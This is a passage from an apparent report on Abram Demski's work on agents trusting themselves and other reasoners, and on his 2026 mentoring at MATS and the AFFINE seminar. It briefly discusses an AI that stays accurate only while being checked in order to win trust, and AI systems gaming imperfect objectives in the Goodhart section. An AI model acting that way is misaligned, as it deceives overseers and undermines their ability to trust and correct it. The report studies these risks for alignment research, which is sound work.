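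Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best alternative. The robot knows how it will decide on Tuesday but not what it will decide, as Vingean reflection requires. The approach came from work by Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen during an internship at MIRI. An earlier version, included in an appendix to the paper, used a cruder assumption in the fourth step, namely that knowing what the agent does in one situation never changes what is best in another.

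Demski and colleagues acknowledge several weak points. The limits on self-modification are severe. The agent also has to reason about its own expectations, and probability theory needs careful handling to allow this without contradiction. The third step is the most doubtful, because the robot must know how good its Tuesday choice will be, or overestimate it, before knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it almost violates the principle the theorem is meant to satisfy.

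### Agents that learn by thinking

To do better, Demski and colleagues want a theory for agents that haven't finished their calculations. This brings back the difficulty of combining UDT with a logical inductor's unreliable early beliefs. They use a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to show what they want instead. A perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. After heads, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses, because paying would now only lose it $10. An agent following UDT pays, because before the flip the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

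Now suppose the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing the same flips, the best policy is to learn from them and pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of practice flips the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the flips and pay, since the average coin is fair. UDT 1.1 can therefore act as if it learns when learning is advantageous. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that it isn't bound by bad early guesses.

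But it is unclear what such an agent "observes" when it thinks. They suggest treating its entire set of beliefs as the observation. However, a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. Eisenstat proposed a way to price these long sentences so that each day's change in belief looks like ordinary learning from evidence. Today's probability for a claim has to equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. This leaves a loophole, because an inductor can satisfy the rule by being certain that its prices will never change. Soto added that an agent that believes something about all cases should also believe it about each case, even when the sentence is very long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these will lead to a more realistic theorem, but they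 haven't proved one.

### After the first paper

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, was for the second ILIAD conference in August 2025. The first paper had treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that is certain to work, though he and his coauthors said in a footnote that they weren't convinced this was the best approach. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of an agent that is part of its world, such as a robot that could damage its circuits by going out in the rain as well as by soldering them. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

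Ed, a mathematics PhD student who mentions no connection with Demski's group, takes up the weakest step of the first paper's proof in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. Ed first lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by a small amount. The proof still works, except that self-modification can look better by up to that same amount. Ed then has the agent learn over many rounds, using a model of limited rationality that Demski published with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2023, and argues that the average error shrinks to zero. This requires either further assumptions about how the agent's decisions depend on one another or a commitment by the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often, which an agent that acts only once can't make.

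In February 2026 Demski was trying to settle on his next tiling theorem. He wrote in *Coherent Care* that he had many ideas for improving on the two papers but found it hard to narrow them down to an achievable next step, and that he kept thinking about particular friends who were still not convinced of UDT.

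## Mentoring at MATS and AFFINE, 2026

On 17 January 2026 Demski announced in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he would mentor at MATS that summer. Applications closed the next day. He had funding for his own research until the end of the year and was asking for donations for 2027. He also mentored at AFFINE's first seminar, which ended on 28 May, just before the MATS program began.

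### How MATS works

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the name now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS places its fellows in streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors, and likens applying to a stream to applying to a PhD supervisor. The summer 2026 program ran from June to August. MATS planned it as its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

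MATS mentors only partly decide who joins them. In the process MATS describes for a later cohort, staff first screen a general application, and people who pass apply to particular streams. Mentors read those applications, often interview or test applicants, and rank the ones they want. MATS combines their rankings with the applicants' own and makes each successful applicant one offer. Until summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applications, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey of former fellows. Demski therefore probably saw only people who had already passed the staff screening.

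Fellows normally work 40 hours a week on a research project, write a plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a MATS research manager, who helps when they get stuck. With a mentor's endorsement, they can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of applicants get one. Even without an extension, MATS fellows spend about three times as long on a project as Demski's mentees at AI Safety Camp signed up for.

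Demski's stream is in the theory track, where MATS describes the methods as largely paper, pen and proof. MATS wants a paper, a report or a formal result by the end, though it expects many theory fellows to keep improving their results afterwards.

There is no clear sign that Demski mentored at MATS before 2026. SERI MATS, as the program was then called, named 17 mentors for winter 2022, including Soares, Critch, Armstrong and Kosoy, and 15 for summer 2023, including Kokotajlo and Wentworth. Demski is on neither list, though both may be incomplete.

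In 2024, a reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested asking MATS whether it would "still accept" Demski as a mentor for the coming winter. The reader also hoped that MATS would let people apply to him until mid-November, so "still" more likely referred to how late in the year it was than to any earlier mentoring there. The reader guessed that Demski might find slightly better candidates at MATS, but later withdrew the guess.

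Paul Rapoport, one of Demski's AI Safety Camp mentees, came to him from MATS. Rapoport was a fellow there in summer 2024, but under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, as MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* shows. Rapoport already had a PhD in mathematics and had finished a postdoc.

### The summer stream

Demski began the description of his stream on the MATS site by telling applicants that a proposed safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. In his view, researchers have to keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion, though they cannot prove absolute safety from no assumptions. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do this when one agent has to trust another, because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. An employee's long record of honesty, for example, is weaker evidence than a bridge's record of carrying lorries,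 because the employee may have been waiting for access to the safe.

The stream's first topic was an agent that trusts itself, the subject of his two ILIAD papers. Demski offered a second line of work that was more speculative but closer to current systems. If the theory goes well, it should eventually produce advice for engineers who build systems such as large language models. He wanted to guess that advice now and use the guesses as ideas for machine learning research. He had written up some of these ideas in January and already found someone interested in trying experiments.

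By default, Demski would meet each fellow alone for an hour every week and hold a two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators might join. This is more than MATS requires of a mentor and close to what he had done at AI Safety Camp. He planned to stay in Grand Rapids during the program, while most MATS fellows work in Berkeley, so he presumably held most of these meetings online. He let fellows help choose their topics, whereas some other mentors that summer assigned the direction themselves. He would tell fellows where his research stood and ask what interested them, and they would settle on a topic by the second week.

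Demski required applicants to be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility. He preferred people who knew updateless decision theory (UDT) and, less importantly, logical induction. As a rule of thumb, he said that how well someone fits is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill.

Multiplying favours people who are decent at both philosophy and mathematics. Someone with 5 out of 10 for each skill gets 25, while someone with 9 and 2 gets only 18, despite having the higher total. Demski does not apply the rule strictly. He says that an excellent philosopher with almost no mathematics could be an OK fit, although multiplying would give that person a score near zero and he has just listed proofs as essential. He expects this person to struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. An excellent mathematician with no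 philosophy could also be an OK fit, but might not see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting.

Demski had answered a similar question in 2024, when a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether philosophical or mathematical skill was the bottleneck in his research. He replied that he had set out several concrete goals that people could approach as mathematics problems, with less philosophy. But he said new tiling theorems need new ideas, which take philosophical skill. The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* supports this second point, since its proof is short and the difficulty lies in choosing the assumptions.

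The names, projects and results of his summer fellows do not appear to be public. That is weak evidence about how the summer went, because theory takes time to write up and anyone who got an extension would still be working in December. MATS advertises that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety and security, but that figure excludes these fellows.

### One inductor trusting another

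Demski later wrote a different description of his stream. In it, he sets decision theory aside and asks when one logical inductor should trust another, where the first represents human science and philosophy and the second represents progress in AI. MATS does not say which cohort this version is for. It used the self-trust version for summer 2026 and also printed it beside the dates for its first autumn cohort, so the newer version is most likely for winter 2027. MATS closed applications for that cohort on 6 September 2026, and its fellows start on 19 January.

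Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, which is a market in mathematical claims, comes to set its current prices in line with what it expects its later prices to be. Roughly, if a mature market had the information that a claim will sell for more than 70 cents next year, the claim's price today would be at least about 70 cents. This makes sense because next year's market is the same market with more proofs to work from. Two separate markets have no such connection, so the result does not establish how the human inductor should treat the AI's prices.

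Suppose the AI market publishes its prices, and traders in the human market can read them. If the AI keeps being right about claims that humans later settle for themselves, a trader who copies its prices will make money, and the human market will come to agree with the AI about claims of that kind. Humans would then have good reason to trust the AI about the digits of π, but less reason to trust it about philosophy, where proofs settle few of the important claims, so traders seldom find out who was right.

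Even a perfect record may not be enough, because an AI trying to gain people's trust can be accurate for as long as they are checking. Demski warned MATS applicants about patterns that break in this way. Logical inductors also learn only in the long run. A market can recover from trusting a bad source for a while, but people who hand over too much control too early may be unable to correct the mistake.

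The change of direction probably goes back to Demski's doubt in 2024 that tiling results for logical inductors would teach much about humans and AI. The new question is about two different reasoners from the start. It also doesn't require a finished decision theory, because a logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions.

Humans and AI may also think in different concepts. If the AI invents a new one, the human market has no shares in the claims that use it. Demski had written in January that researchers might soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in ways that still work when concepts change. Most of his hope came from *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. Fellows who take up the new question will presumably need logical induction more than UDT, the opposite of the preference he stated for the summer.

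### AFFINE's seminar

AFFINE held its seminar in a chateau at Hostačov, in the countryside near Prague. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* offered 30 free places and a month of learning, explaining and debating, with no attempt to produce new research. The organisers thought most work in AI safety neglected the problem of aligning a superintelligence in favour of monitoring and steering weaker systems. When a reader asked how much mathematics applicants needed, they answered that some topics would require it, but being a truth-seeker and a fast learner was far more important. Most of the thirty who came had some background in science or mathematics.

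Demski gave a talk by video on the varieties of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, which a school exam can illustrate:

- A school that admits the pupils with the best marks will get some who were merely lucky.
- Marks and knowledge may go together for most pupils, while the very highest marks go to people who memorised old papers.
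- Giving everyone the answers in advance raises marks without raising knowledge, because knowledge produces marks and marks don't produce knowledge.
- Once places depend on the exam, some pupils have a reason to cheat.

An AI system that pursues an imperfect statement of what people want could go wrong in any of these ways. One proposed remedy is a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that this kind of softer optimisation seemed a critical safety tool.

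Participants did most of the teaching at AFFINE. An app listed topics and reading, and participants could mark the topics they were willing to explain so that others could book a session with them. The organisers argued that there are too few good mentors, and that following one mentor does not encourage newcomers to take the initiative. They also thought that teaching a subject forces people to reorganise their understanding of it. Next time they want fewer scheduled activities and a better way to match people for "transmitting" and "receiving", roles that MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* described in 2019.

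The organisers struggled to convince participants that nobody would judge them by their output. People kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and deliver it. One participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through in which the organisers told everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on having something to show. The organisers eventually found that it worked best to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theoretical thinking and nothing that anyone could finish in a month.

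Two of Demski's former mentees, Rapoport and Roman Malov, were connected with the seminar. AFFINE announced Rapoport as a mentor, but he may not have taken part, since the organisers did not include him among the 19 mentors they thanked afterwards. They thanked Malov and several others for helping in other ways, but did not say what he did. Linda Linsefors, whose work at MIRI led to the main theorem of *Understanding Trust*, was one of the mentors.

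A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. On average, they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. These scores are high, but participants were rating a month of living and studying with many mentors and thirty peers, so we can't infer from them how much anyone learned from Demski, who gave his talk remotely.

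In its funding request, AFFINE scheduled a second seminar for January and planned a longer fellowship. It was also discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS, another organisation that trains AI safety researchers. AFFINE has not said whether Demski will teach at the second seminar.

### What to train people for

The organisers also based the seminar on a view of what AI will leave for people to do. AI models are already very good at coding, technical mathematics and other work where answers are easy to check. The organisers expect them to keep improving fastest at such work, because developers can easily reward success in training. It is much harder to reward a model for asking the right question in a field that has not agreed on its questions. The organisers therefore want to train people to find those questions and state them clearly.

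Demski's experience supports the first part of this. The organisers quote him as saying that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was past a tipping point for him, and that he could now "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new sense. They add that Anthropic's later model, Fable, is much better still at research mathematics.

The rest of the argument is a forecast and is less certain. Models may be slow to learn a skill that is hard to reward, but they could still pick it up in other ways. Demski's remark could even count against the organisers' argument, because much of his research consists of looking for the right definitions and assumptions, and he doesn't say whether Claude helped with those or only with the proofs.

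The organisers' better argument doesn't depend on the forecast. They expect AI developers to hand much of the work of aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems, and people find it very hard to judge work they couldn't do themselves. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they won't know when to trust an AI that produces it. This is a practical version of Demski's question about the two inductors.

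The organisers also blame other training programs for pushing newcomers towards smaller problems. They argue that when a program aims for results within months, people accept an existing way of looking at the problem because they have no time to find a better one. This criticism applies to MATS, where Demski also taught that summer, because it asks its theory fellows for a concrete result in ten to twelve weeks. His MATS fellows had until the second week to choose a topic, which is little time for someone who hopes to rethink the field.

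Better AI may also change whom Demski should choose. If Claude can supply the proofs, a good philosopher who knows little mathematics is at less of a disadvantage than his rule of thumb suggests. The philosopher would still need enough mathematics to tell whether Claude proved the theorem they wanted.
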